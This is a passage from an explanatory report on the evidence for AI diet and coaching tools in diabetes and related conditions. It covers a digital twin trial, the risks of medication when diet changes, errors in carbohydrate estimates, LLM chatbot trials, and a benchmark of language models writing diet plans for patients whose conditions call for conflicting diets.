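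The HbA1c results are better evidence that the programme helped. Stopping glucose-lowering drugs normally raises HbA1c, yet the programme group's average fell by a full point more than the usual-care average, even as many in the programme were coming off drugs. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have made some try harder, but this could not have affected how the laboratory measured HbA1c.

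### Which drugs the patients stopped

Cleveland Clinic reports the share of the programme group taking each type of drug before and after. The table's last column gives the main danger of cutting carbohydrate sharply without adjusting the drug.

| Drug type | At the start | At 12 months | Main danger with a sharp cut in carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 receptor agonists | 41% | 6% | Low risk of hypoglycaemia unless combined with insulin or a sulfonylurea |
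| DPP-4 inhibitors | 33% | 3% | Low risk of hypoglycaemia unless combined with insulin or a sulfonylurea |
| Sulfonylureas | 31% | 17% | Hypoglycaemia |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | 27% | 1% | Ketoacidosis |
| Insulin | 24% | 13% | Hypoglycaemia |

In usual care, use of each type rose or barely changed. Pantalone and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

More than half of the people taking insulin or a sulfonylurea at the start of the trial were apparently still taking it a year later. Some may have needed it, since after nine years of diabetes the pancreas may make too little insulin to control blood sugar without medication. These patients needed the closest monitoring because their drugs were the most likely to cause hypoglycaemia when their diet changed, but neither the paper's abstract nor Cleveland Clinic's accounts of the trial give the number of hypoglycaemic episodes.

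Taking fewer drugs is also not always better. SGLT2 inhibitors protect the heart and kidneys in some patients, and HbA1c does not measure the loss of that protection. In TechTarget's *How digital twin tech could boost type 2 diabetes outcomes*, Kevin Pantalone, the trial's lead investigator, said the trial was not an argument against GLP-1 drugs, especially for patients who also take them for another condition such as chronic kidney disease. A clinician's sound decision to keep such a patient on the drug would have counted as a failure in the trial.

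Twin Health's marketing omits these distinctions. Pennic (2026) reports that the company has launched a service to help employers spend less on GLP-1 drugs, and repeats the claim that 85% of trial participants stopped taking them. That figure covers only the participants who were taking a GLP-1 drug, whose number fell from 41 to 6. The claim that participants lost roughly twice as much weight as the control group covers everyone in the programme, not just those who stopped taking the drugs.

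Twin Health also advertises that 19% of its participants achieved "Rx-free remission", compared with 1% in usual care. Its definition allows metformin, but Pantalone and colleagues report a much higher figure, 52.5%, for 90 days at target with metformin allowed. The 19% probably refers to people who took no glucose-lowering drugs. The paper's abstract reports no significant difference between the groups on that outcome.

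Twin Health was also involved in the research. trials.co's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment* (2021) lists the Cleveland Clinic as sponsor and Twin Health as collaborator. In a trial registry, the sponsor is the organisation responsible for the study, not necessarily its funder. Lisa Shah, the company's chief medical officer, co-wrote the paper and told Healthcare Innovation's *Using ‘Digital Twins’ to Address Chronic Metabolic Conditions* that "we built the protocol" in 2021. Company involvement is common in trials of commercial products, but it is still a reason to want the trial repeated by researchers with no link to Twin Health, ideally at several clinics, since this trial took place at one.

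The two trials conflict less than their headline results suggest. The Sydney researchers kept the drug the same and changed only how people chose their food, which made almost no difference. The Cleveland researchers changed the food, coaching, monitoring and drugs together, in patients with more advanced disease, and found a large benefit. Much of that benefit may have come from the coaches, clinicians and sensors. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same coaches, monitors and prescribing clinicians, but giving only one group the food predictions.

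*One-year outcomes of a digital twin intervention for type 2 diabetes* describes 1,853 people who completed a year of a digital twin programme in everyday use. Their average HbA1c fell by 1.8 percentage points, and their average number of diabetes drugs fell from 1.9 to 0.5. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of these changes the programme caused. It also left out the 6.6% of enrollees who were lost to follow-up.

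### When the diet changes but the prescription does not

A doctor chooses a dose to suit how a patient eats at the time. If the patient then eats very differently, the same dose can be too strong, sometimes from the first meal. Insulin is the clearest example. Suppose a man injects a fixed 6 units before a dinner that usually contains 60 g of carbohydrate. If he swaps the rice for vegetables on an app's advice, and the meal now contains 30 g, he has taken about twice the insulin he needs, even if the app counted the carbohydrate correctly and the dinner is healthy.

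Sulfonylureas, like injected insulin, can cause low blood sugar, but patients may overlook the risk because they don't connect a tablet with food. These drugs make the pancreas release insulin even when blood sugar is low, and their effect can last most of a day. Someone who takes one at breakfast and skips lunch on an app's fasting plan can become confused or collapse in the afternoon. Exercise adds to the risk. Beta-blockers, which some people take for high blood pressure, can hide the warning signs of trembling and a pounding heart.

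For people taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, the danger of a very-low-carbohydrate diet is ketoacidosis. The drug lowers blood sugar, so the body makes less insulin, and the diet reduces insulin further. When insulin falls far enough, fat cells release fat, which the liver turns into acids called ketones. Small amounts are harmless, but ketones can build up faster than the body clears them, particularly in someone who is ill, dehydrated or already short of insulin.

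Ordinary diabetic ketoacidosis can be recognised by very high blood sugar. A patient taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, however, can be dangerously ill with a near-normal reading, because the drug keeps draining glucose into the urine. Monitoring with escalation may therefore miss the condition if alerts are set only for very high or very low glucose. The early symptoms are nausea, tiredness and stomach pain, which a chatbot or a patient could easily mistake for effects of the first week of a strict diet. A blood ketone test can detect the problem, but having a clinician decide before the diet begins whether the patient should stop the drug is safer still. Participants in the Cleveland trial faced less of this risk, because the programme avoided extreme carbohydrate restriction and almost everyone on an SGLT2 inhibitor came off it.

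Blood-pressure drugs can also become too strong, though usually more slowly. By a common rule of thumb, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) falls by about 1 mmHg for each kilogram of weight lost. A woman who loses 8 kg might therefore see a fall of 8 mmHg, about as much as from one standard-dose tablet, and eating less salt lowers it further. If she keeps taking the same tablets, she may feel faint when she stands up, and an older person may fall and break a hip. Diuretics, which make the body pass more salt and water, also increase the risk of dehydration on a low-salt diet. Some 40% of the Sydney participants had high blood pressure, so it is common even in people with early diabetes.

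The woman in the first section, who has high blood pressure and takes an SGLT2 inhibitor and a sulfonylurea, could have all of these problems on one diet. A dietitian might foresee them, but in many health systems cannot change her prescriptions. A doctor, or a nurse or pharmacist who can prescribe, needs to know about her diet before she starts it. An appointment six weeks later would be too late, because the sulfonylurea can cause hypoglycaemia on the first evening of the diet.

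Micaela Karlsen, quoted in The Hospitalist, defines deprescribing as "a planned and supervised process of dose reduction or discontinuation". Doctors have much more guidance on adding diabetes drugs than on removing them. The American College of Lifestyle Medicine, which promotes treatment through diet and exercise, describes safely reducing drugs after a lifestyle change as a critical gap in care. An AI coach that tells patients to ask their doctor about their medicines may therefore send them to a doctor who has no standard procedure for reducing doses.

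Supervision has to continue after patients stop taking their drugs, because diets lapse. In Sydney, the 72 people who gave a blood sample a year after they started, months after the diet programme had ended, had kept only part of their improvement in HbA1c. If a clinician has stopped a patient's drugs because of a diet and the patient then returns to old habits, blood sugar will climb again, and someone has to notice and restart treatment. The Cleveland trial ended at 12 months, so nobody yet knows how often its participants will need to restart their drugs.

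### Carbohydrate estimates and insulin doses

Many people who take insulin before meals match the dose to the carbohydrate on the plate. Two personal figures govern the calculation: how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and how far one unit lowers blood sugar. Suppose that for one woman a unit covers 10 g and lowers blood sugar by 50 mg/dL. She photographs a dinner that contains 45 g, and an app estimates 75 g. She takes 7.5 units when she needed 4.5:

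30 g ÷ 10 g per unit = 3 extra units

3 units × 50 mg/dL per unit = 150 mg/dL too far (8.3 mmol/L)

If the correct dose would have left her at 120 mg/dL, the calculation now gives −30, which is impossible. In practice, her body would release hormones that raise her blood sugar, and she would probably feel ill and eat something. But the extra insulin is more than enough to cause severe hypoglycaemia, especially if she goes to sleep after dinner. She would need roughly 30 g of extra carbohydrate to offset the extra insulin.

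By the same figures, each gram of overestimate lowers this woman's glucose by 5 mg/dL, so an error of only 10 g would take her from 120 to 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia. An underestimate of 30 g would leave her about 150 mg/dL too high. This is harmful if it happens often, but a single high reading is usually much less urgent than a severe low.

A language model can easily make an error of 30 g of carbohydrate, even when its arithmetic is right, because it may start from the wrong number. Cooked white rice contains about 28 g of carbohydrate per 100 g, so misjudging a serving by a little over 100 g is enough. A photograph taken from above shows the width of a bowl but not its depth, and it cannot show sugar dissolved in a sauce. In a written description, "100 g of rice" means about 28 g of carbohydrate if the rice is cooked and about 80 g if it is dry. American food labels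 count fibre as carbohydrate and European ones do not, which can change the figure for a bowl of beans by 15 g.

The harm from a wrong carbohydrate estimate depends on how the software uses it. TechTarget describes how Twin Health's app rates a photographed meal by colour and shows the expected blood-sugar curve. If the app misjudges the carbohydrate in a burrito bowl by 30 g, it may show orange instead of red, and the patient eats a less suitable meal. In an insulin calculator, the same mistake could put someone in hospital. Adding dose advice to a food-photo app therefore makes a tolerable error safety-critical, even if the image model has not changed.

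In tests, general chatbots have often given inadequate diet advice for people who depend on insulin. *Artificial Intelligence in Dietary Recommendations for Type 1 Diabetes* (Alqahtani, 2025) evaluated three chatbots on 60 cases of type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. Dietitians invented the cases, giving details such as weight, activity, insulin regimen and glucose targets. Two clinical experts compared each chatbot's plan with a dietitian's and accepted 36 of the 60 plans from ChatGPT-4o (60%), 30 from Google's Bard (50%) and 16 from Microsoft's Bing AI (27%).

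These chatbots are now several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher. The grading was also coarse, because the experts marked a plan "incomplete" whether it was too generic, lacked an essential part or ignored the patient's circumstances. The scores therefore do not distinguish a generic plan from a dangerous one or measure errors in grams. However, the chatbots received the insulin regimen, which a real user might leave out.

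A dose calculator could allow for uncertainty in its carbohydrate estimate. If the app in the example had reported that the dinner contained 45 to 75 g of carbohydrate, the woman could have taken insulin for 45 g and checked her glucose two or three hours later, following a correction plan agreed with her clinician. At worst, her glucose would have been 150 mg/dL too high for part of the evening, which she could have treated safely.

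## A seven-week trial of a language-model diet chatbot

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on real people who were trying to eat better, whereas the app in the Johns Hopkins diabetes prevention trial did not use a language model and the chatbots Alqahtani tested wrote plans for invented patients. For seven weeks, 81 people kept a food diary and a chatbot commented on it. For some, a language model reworded the comments, and for others it also offered counselling on problems such as stress eating. Both features had done well in earlier tests, but neither consistently improved people's diet, mood or use of the chatbot.

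### How the chatbot worked

The researchers started with a rule-based chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. It read each person's diary in MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app, and sent back summaries built from templates, such as how the day's protein compared with the person's goal. They randomly assigned participants to three versions:

- 26 people received only the templated summaries;
- 27 received the same summaries reworded by Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters;
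- 28 received the reworded summaries and could also ask for counselling.

For the counselling, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, which means they trained it further on examples of the task. The examples came from a collection of about 2,400 dietary struggles described by members of the public, with about 100,000 supportive replies that experts had annotated. When a user described a struggle, the conversation followed a fixed sequence:

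1. **Reflection.** The model restated the problem and the user said whether it had understood. If not, it tried again, up to a set number of times.
2. **Comfort.** It offered reassurance that the problem was understandable.
3. **Reframing.** It pointed out something positive about the situation.
4. **Suggestion.** The chatbot asked permission to give advice, and then proposed a practical step.

In one example, a user writes that they eat more because of stress. The model checks that it has understood, calls eating an understandable way to cope, says that noticing the link is useful, and suggests trying deep breathing or meditation from the next day.

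The model had no access to the food diary when it wrote these replies, so someone whose diary showed skipped lunches could get the same advice about evening snacking as someone who ate regular meals. No clinician supervised the conversations. The researchers left out meal recommendations for safety reasons, and thought it too dangerous to test a chatbot that would answer any question.

### Good ratings before the trial

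Before the trial, 20 native English speakers compared templated messages with reworded ones. On average, about 65% preferred the reworded version and 72% found it more natural. Six of the 20 noticed a difference in meaning in at least one message, and four of them pointed to the same message about protein, in which the rewording seemed to have mixed up 40% and 60%. Such errors were rare, but dieters could act on the wrong number.

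To choose a counselling model, the researchers fine-tuned six candidates and scored how closely their replies matched those in the expert-annotated collection. Llama 3 came first on two of the three scores, and the researchers also judged its replies coherent and appropriate.

### Diet, mood and engagement

The main dietary measure was the gap between what people logged in MyFitnessPal and their goals, as a percentage of the goal, so lower is better. The table gives each group's average in the first and last weeks.

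| Goal | Templates only | Reworded | Reworded plus counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 22.0 → 21.3 | 25.4 → 24.3 | 26.7 → 23.4 |
| Carbohydrate | 35.0 → 32.5 | 31.9 → 32.8 | 37.6 → 31.2 |
| Protein | 35.4 → 30.9 | 35.8 → 34.2 | 36.0 → 34.6 |
| Fat | 39.0 → 38.5 | 35.7 → 37.1 | 36.2 → 37.2 |
| Sodium | 50.7 → 49.6 | 52.0 → 61.1 | 57.8 → 50.3 |
| Sugar | 52.9 → 50.3 | 49.0 → 49.3 | 50.0 → 53.1 |

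The counselling group improved most on energy, carbohydrate and sodium. Its sodium figure fell by 7.5 points, almost seven times the fall in the templates-only group. However, it had started further from all three goals, so it had more room to improve and would probably have moved somewhat towards the average anyway. In the last week it was still slightly further from its energy and sodium goals than the templates-only group.

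Comparing the first and last weeks also leaves out the five weeks between them. Li and colleagues therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates a trend from every week's data and accounts for the similarity between repeated readings from one person. The counselling group moved towards its sodium goal an estimated 0.88 points a week faster than the templates-only group. Over six weeks that adds up to 5.3 points, close to the raw difference of 6.4.

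The gain was not statistically significant because people's diets varied a lot and the groups were small. The p-value for sodium was 0.29, meaning that if the language-model features had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about 29% of such trials. The p-values were 0.38 for energy and 0.23 for carbohydrate. The sodium p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 points a week in favour of the counselling group to 0.75 points against it. The trial found no reliable benefit but was too small to rule out a useful one, so the paper goes too far in concluding that these models are "unable to effectively promote dietary adherence".

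The measure is also an imperfect guide to health, because falling short of a goal counts as badly as exceeding it by the same amount. Someone who ate half their sodium goal would score as badly as someone who ate one and a half times the goal, though a person with high blood pressure would usually be better off eating the smaller amount.

Participants rated their emotions every week. The researchers expected the counselling group to benefit most, since only that group received comfort, but its positive feelings did not change and its negative feelings rose slightly. The group that received only reworded messages improved most on both scores. None of the differences in mood was statistically significant.

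The number of messages people sent each week fell by about half or more in every group, from 23 to 10 with templates only and from 28 to 13 with counselling. The counselling group kept using the chatbot on about five days a week, while the templates-only group dropped from 5.3 days to 4.4 (p = 0.02). But the chatbot offered counselling every Friday, and that prompt alone could explain much of the difference.

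The only other significant result was that the counselling group did better on carbohydrate than the group with reworded messages alone (p = 0.02). The researchers reported 33 comparisons between groups across diet, mood and engagement. If no feature had any effect, one or two of these would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

In the final survey, 32% of the templates-only group said the chatbot had trouble understanding them, compared with 59% of the group with reworded messages and 50% of the counselling group. All three versions used the same component to interpret what people typed, so perhaps the more fluent messages encouraged people to write more freely than that component could handle. Some participants liked the supportive tone of the counselling, while others found the advice generic or counterproductive. One objected to a reply that presented snacking as "a way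 to fuel your body". The researchers had instructed the model to find a benefit in the struggle during the reframing step, and this reply did so.

### What a current model would change

The trial ran in May and June 2024. The researchers chose a small model partly because the chatbot had to answer many people within seconds on their hardware. They replaced the counselling model before the fifth week, after discovering that they had left most of the suitable replies out of its training. Eight participants later agreed that the counselling had improved, seven disagreed and 13 were neutral.

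A current model would avoid several of these problems. It would handle spelling mistakes and unusual date formats, and would be much less likely to garble a percentage. It could also read weeks of diary entries before replying, so its suggestions could refer to what the person had eaten. It probably wouldn't need the retraining.

The other limits have nothing to do with the model:

- **Group size.** With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only large effects.
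- **Payment.** Participants in the euro area could earn €64 in vouchers, with a double payment in the last week. This probably kept people in every group logging meals and may have hidden a difference that would appear when nobody is paid.
- **Self-logged food.** Counselling might change what people record without changing what they eat.
- **Technical faults.** The chatbot lost access to MyFitnessPal for about four days, during which it could not comment on the diaries.
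- **No clinician and no clinical measurements.** Nobody took blood samples, and the results do not include changes in weight.

The participants were also mostly women and well educated, and some wanted to maintain or gain weight. We can therefore learn little from the trial about people with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure. The lack of a clinician would matter more with a better model, because developers would be tempted to let it recommend the meals that Li and colleagues left out.

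### Newer trials of language-model coaches

Researchers at Stanford University had earlier built GPTCoach, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that runs the first session of a physical activity programme. It uses motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the coach draws out a person's own reasons to change. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) put a version of this coach into an iPhone app with weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grows as the user completes workouts. They randomly assigned 54 Apple Watch owners to either this app or one with the same main features but no language model.

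Over four weeks, both groups became more active. Participants walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than in the previous three months, and the share getting at least 150 minutes of activity a week doubled from 36% to 72%. The study had no untreated group and took place in May and June, so better weather may explain some of the increase. The group with the language model gained an estimated 692 fewer steps a day than the control group, with a standard error of 432, so the difference could be due to chance. Its activity seemed to fade more slowly, but four weeks is too short to tell whether it would have overtaken the control group.

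People with the language model spent more than five times as long in the app as the control group. Their belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 in the control group, but Jörke and colleagues did not run significance tests on the survey answers. They suggest that such changes in attitude may help people stay active later, though the trial ended too soon to test this. Some users wanted a tougher coach. One complained that the chatbot was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan.

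A smaller trial had a more favourable result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* describes a 2025 pilot in which Oh and colleagues randomised 36 people. Those who used a conversational AI were more physically active than the control group.

All three trials measured behaviour, mood or attitudes, and none showed an effect on a disease. Trials that measure health are rarer, but *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes two. In one, six overweight but healthy students in Thailand followed an exercise programme written by ChatGPT and had a lower body mass index after eight weeks than three students in a control group. Nine people are too few to support any general conclusion.

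The other trial, by Persell and colleagues, randomised 333 adults with uncontrolled high blood pressure. One group used a conversational coaching app, and the other used a tracking app and a home blood-pressure monitor. After six months, systolic pressure was 2.0 mmHg lower with the coaching app, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.9 mmHg lower to 0.8 mmHg higher. The coaching app used proprietary algorithms and may not have included a language model, so the trial provides only indirect evidence about current chatbots.

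Other studies of chatbots and blood pressure have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* found nine studies of chatbots of any kind, five of which reported blood pressure. In one programme, patients were more likely than those in usual care to have their blood pressure under control at six and 12 months. Two other studies found no significant difference between the chatbot and control groups.

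Older chatbots have more evidence behind them. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* summarises a meta-analysis by Singh and colleagues of 19 trials, each with 25 to 958 participants. Chatbots increased physical activity and fruit and vegetable intake and improved sleep, though most of the studies were of low quality. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 735 steps a day and notes that these chatbots predate modern language models. These outcomes are again mostly behavioural, and the meta-analysis did not show that chatbots lower HbA1c or prevent heart attacks.

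The meta-analysis does not contradict the nutrition trial or Bloom, because the control groups in those two trials already had software that tracked their behaviour and sent reminders. A language model could show a benefit only by adding something to that. Persell and colleagues also compared coaching with tracking. Tracking may produce most of the benefit, as the Johns Hopkins participants' own ratings suggested. But all three trials could have missed a modest benefit from coaching, and a person who has no support might still gain from a chatbot that includes tracking.

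### Why well-rated replies may not change behaviour

Experts often grade language models' written answers higher than those of professionals. In *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson gave ChatGPT-4o 100 questions that dietitians had already answered on public websites. Dietitians who did not know the source of the answers rated their quality at an average of 4.48 out of 5 for the chatbot and 2.56 for the dietitians. A different group of four graded each set, so some of the gap may reflect stricter graders. A short website answer is also a poor substitute for a consultation, where the dietitian can ask questions.

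Small models can do well on such tests too. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate Dietary Feedback Similar to Human Experts*, Dai, Cui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 6 billion parameters to comment on meals that people had logged in a weight-management app. Four dietitians graded its comments on 20 cases, and their grades for professionalism and usefulness did not differ significantly from those for experts' comments. The model was smaller than the one that had little measurable effect in the seven-week trial.

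These graders judge a single reply, usually within minutes of reading it, so they cannot judge how well a chatbot helps someone stick to a plan. Someone trying to lose weight may already know what to eat, but has to act on that advice at dinner, after a long day, for months. In interviews, Bloom's users mostly credited the weekly plan, the garden and the notifications with keeping them on track, and said the chatbot was useful for adjusting the plan when it rained or when they missed a workout.

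People's opinions of a coach can be misleading about how well it works. Li, Liang and colleagues gave 13 people three versions of a GPT-4o-based activity coach over six weeks, each expressing a different level of empathy. Participants had trouble telling the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. However, the more empathetic versions were associated with larger average increases in steps. With only 13 people, this could be chance, but it is a reason to measure activity as well as satisfaction.

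Only three of the 13 studies in *Large language models for promoting physical activity* collected objective activity data, and only two followed people over time.

Another Stanford project first tested which messages people preferred and is now testing whether the messages change behaviour. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* describes MHC-Coach, a model trained to match its messages to how ready a person is to change. In a test with 632 people, 68% preferred its message to one written by a human expert when both suited their stage. Stanford Medicine's *my heart counts* (2026) describes a trial in which participants receive, in random order, a week of AI-written messages and a week of generic step reminders. The trial can show whether the AI-written messages get people walking more that week, but not whether they keep it up.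 Tundra Space's copy of a trial registration describes plans to test the messages in people with type 2 diabetes, then run a longer trial of the model as a chatbot that holds them to their activity goals.

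## Diet plans for patients whose conditions call for conflicting diets

Many people with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure or obesity also have another disease, and the diet recommended for one condition can make the other worse. Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, had nine language models write diet plans for 76 invented patients, 44 of whom had at least one guideline conflict, meaning that the diets recommended for two of their conditions contradicted each other. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best, fully resolving 89% of the conflicts in English, while two small models resolved none. Other AI models graded the plans, and most of the graders found a safety-critical error in 5% to 8% of the plans from the GPT and Claude models. Most of the stronger models' errors concerned patients with kidney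 disease.

### Why two good diets can clash

Expert groups usually write dietary guidelines for one disease at a time. Kidney disease causes many of the conflicts because damaged kidneys clear less potassium, phosphorus and protein waste from the blood. Whole grains and beans are good for people with diabetes but contain a lot of both minerals. Extra protein helps people keep muscle while they lose weight, but it can exceed the limit for advanced kidney disease. Diets for diabetes and gout can also conflict. A low-carbohydrate diet based on meat may lower blood sugar, but meat is rich in purines, which the body turns into the uric acid that causes gout attacks.

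Kidney guidelines also differ on protein. KDIGO (2025), an international guideline body, advises patients to eat no more than 0.8 g per kilogram of body weight a day. The US guideline, KDOQI, suggests 0.55 to 0.60 g for stable patients without diabetes and 0.6 to 0.8 g for those with it, according to *Personalized Nutrition in Chronic Kidney Disease*. *Clinical practice guideline on undernutrition in chronic kidney disease* recommends 0.8 to 1.0 g in advanced disease and finds too little evidence to recommend low-protein diets routinely. Once a patient starts haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, the same guideline raises the target to 1.1 to 1.4 g, so a plan written before dialysis may no longer be suitable.

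Earlier chatbots handled such cases badly. In a study described by Göz and colleagues, three of ten chatbots advised the same patient both to cut protein and to eat more of it. But that study used a single complex case, and the only earlier evaluation with a separate group of cases involving conflicting diets had just six. Researchers therefore could not tell whether the chatbots struggled with the conflicts or with complicated patients in general.

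### Cases, checklists and judges

The 76 invented patients had one to three of six conditions: type 2 diabetes, moderate to severe kidney disease without dialysis, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and coeliac disease. Twenty-four had one condition, 32 had two with conflicting diets, and 12 had three. The other eight had two conditions with compatible diets, such as high blood pressure and obesity, so that the researchers could separate the effect of conflicting diets from the effect of having two diseases. Most cases also included a drug or circumstance that changes the right advice, such as metformin, the blood thinner warfarin or a plan to fast during Ramadan.

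Software calculated each patient's targets from 53 rules, most of them based on guidelines. A dietitian reviewed the rules before any model received a case, approving 49 and correcting four. The researchers then wrote a checklist for each patient, with 816 items across all the checklists. Some items listed what a plan had to include, such as a protein target within the patient's range, and others listed what it had to avoid, such as bulgur or wheat bread for someone with coeliac disease. Sixty items specified how the plan had to resolve a conflict.

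Items about safety or the main numerical targets counted double, and partly met items earned half credit. A plan that met three double-weight items, partly met a fourth and missed two single-weight items would score 7 points out of 10, a coverage of 70%. The conflict score gave no credit for partial answers.

In October 2026, each model received every case once in Turkish and once in English, which produced 1,368 plans. The request asked for daily targets, a one-day menu, foods to avoid and any interactions between drugs and food. It did not name a guideline or supply the targets.

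The language models Mistral Medium, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the plans. Language models tend to rate their own writing more highly, so none graded a plan from its own developer, and each plan had three or four judges. When the judges reached no majority on a double-weight item, an additional model decided it. The judges also listed any advice that could harm the particular patient. A plan received a safety-critical flag if at least two of three judges, or three of four, reported a critical problem.

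To check the judges, the dietitian graded 24 plans without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. She agreed with the panel on 271 of 300 checklist items (90%).

### One woman, two sets of targets

One of the patients is a 46-year-old woman who is 156 cm tall, weighs 91.5 kg and is lightly active. She has obesity and kidney disease, and takes losartan, a blood-pressure drug. If obesity were her only condition, the study's rules would start from a standard formula for the energy her body uses at rest, adjust it for activity, and subtract 500 to 750 kcal a day so that she loses weight:

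(10 × 91.5) + (6.25 × 156) − (5 × 46) − 161 = 1,499 kcal at rest

1,499 × 1.375 = 2,061 kcal a day

2,061 − 750 = 1,311 kcal, and 2,061 − 500 = 1,561 kcal

The kidney rules instead set a minimum amount of energy per kilogram. For people with obesity, the study used an adjusted weight, which is the ideal weight plus a quarter of the excess. The published figures imply an ideal body mass index of 24 for her:

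24 × 1.56² = 58.4 kg ideal weight

58.4 + 0.25 × (91.5 − 58.4) = 66.7 kg adjusted weight

66.7 × 25 kcal = 1,668 kcal minimum

Because the obesity target is entirely below this minimum, the study set her range at the minimum plus 200 kcal. The protein targets, based on the same adjusted weight, are 0.55 to 0.8 g per kilogram for kidney disease and 1.0 to 1.5 g per kilogram for obesity alone.

| | Obesity rules alone | Kidney rules | GPT-6 Luna's plan |
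|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kcal a day) | About 1,310–1,560 | 1,668–1,868 | About 1,500 |
| Protein (g a day) | 67–100 | 37–53 | About 50 |

The two sets of targets do not overlap for energy or protein. The kidney rules take priority in the study's answer key. The woman would still lose weight, but more slowly, because 1,668 to 1,868 kcal is about 190 to 390 kcal less than she uses.

GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, kept protein within the kidney limit and warned against protein powders. But its energy target of 1,500 kcal, which fits the obesity rule, was 168 kcal below the kidney minimum. Two of the three judges flagged this as a safety-critical error. The plan covered 68% of its checklist.

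The energy minimum matters because the plan also restricts protein. When food supplies too little energy, the body burns protein for fuel, including muscle protein. According to *A Step Closer to the “Fourth 90”*, a review of nutrition in people with HIV, kidney patients who eat less than 0.8 g of protein per kilogram a day lose more protein than they take in if they get only 15 to 25 kcal per kilogram, but roughly maintain or gain protein at 25 to 35 kcal. The 1,500 kcal plan gives this woman 22.5 kcal per kilogram, so she could lose muscle as well as fat if she followed it for months. *Nutritional Status Evaluation and Intervention in Chronic Kidney Disease Patients* links this kind of wasting to more hospital stays and deaths.

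A kidney dietitian could still defend the plan. KDOQI's range of 25 to 35 kcal per kilogram is based on low-confidence evidence, and dietitians may adjust it for a patient's weight goals. The result also depends on which weight is used. The plan would pass with her ideal weight of 58.4 kg, which gives a minimum of 1,460 kcal. Her actual weight gives a minimum of 2,288 kcal, which is more than she uses, so eating that much would make her gain weight. *A practical approach to a low protein diet in Brazil* describes a service that uses ideal weight for people with obesity but may prescribe 30 kcal per kilogram. That would give her 1,752 kcal, and the plan would fail again. The scoring also counted the error more than once, because the same number failed two double-weight items and triggered the safety flag.

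### Potassium, losartan and salt substitutes

The potassium risk is more urgent than the missing calories. The woman's kidneys filter blood at well under half the normal rate, so they clear potassium slowly. Losartan slows this further by reducing aldosterone, the hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium. Excess potassium in the blood disturbs the electrical signals that time the heartbeat and can stop the heart. Patients often feel nothing until the level is dangerous, so doctors rely on blood tests. The prescribing information in PrescriberPoint's *Losartan Potassium* calls for monitoring kidney function and potassium in susceptible patients.

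The checklist required the plan to warn her about high-potassium foods and supplements and to ask for monitoring. The warning about food is debatable, because her latest potassium result was normal (4.2 mEq/L). *Mediterranean Diet and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)* notes that KDOQI does not recommend restricting potassium unless blood results are abnormal. KDIGO encourages fruit and other potassium-rich foods at first and advises reviewing the diet as kidney function falls. A plan that allowed her to keep eating fruit and included a blood test would be reasonable, although it might have lost marks.

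Salt substitutes are a clearer danger. The plan has to keep her sodium below 2,000 mg a day, and a substitute is an easy way to make low-salt food taste better. Many of these products replace some or all of the sodium chloride with potassium chloride. Half a teaspoon of pure potassium chloride, about 2.5 g, would add 1.3 g of potassium, roughly as much as three bananas. A language model that repeated the US blood-pressure guideline's general support for salt substitutes, but left out its exception for people like her, would put her at risk, and she might not think to mention a seasoning to her doctor.

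Her doctor would need to know about the salt substitute. *Updates to Management of Adults With Chronic Kidney Disease* recommends that if a blood test shows moderately raised potassium, doctors look at diet and other causes before they stop a drug like losartan. These drugs protect the kidneys and heart, so a patient whose salt substitute goes unnoticed could lose a useful treatment.

### Results by model

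Göz and colleagues sorted the safety-critical flags into clinical hazards and missed targets. Clinical hazards included unsafe potassium advice, forbidden foods and a metformin dose too high for a patient with poor kidney function. Missed targets were energy or protein figures outside the patient's range. The table gives the percentage of plans with each kind of flag, first in English and then in Turkish. Some plans had both kinds. Each model wrote 76 plans in each language, so one plan is 1.3%.

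| Model | Checklist coverage | Conflicts fully resolved | Clinical hazard | Missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 / 92 | 89 / 86 | 0.0 / 3.9 | 5.3 / 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 / 90 | 80 / 83 | 1.3 / 2.6 | 2.6 / 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87 / 87 | 75 / 66 | 2.6 / 3.9 | 2.6 / 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86 / 86 | 64 / 73 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 6.6 / 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85 / 85 | 64 / 57 | 11.8 / 22.4 | 2.6 / 5.3 |
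| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 11.8 / 13.2 | 5.3 / 6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 / 44 | 5 / 0 | 30.3 / 52.6 | 31.6 / 25.0 |
| Cosmos-8B | 39 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 59.2 / 72.4 | 31.6 / 31.6 |
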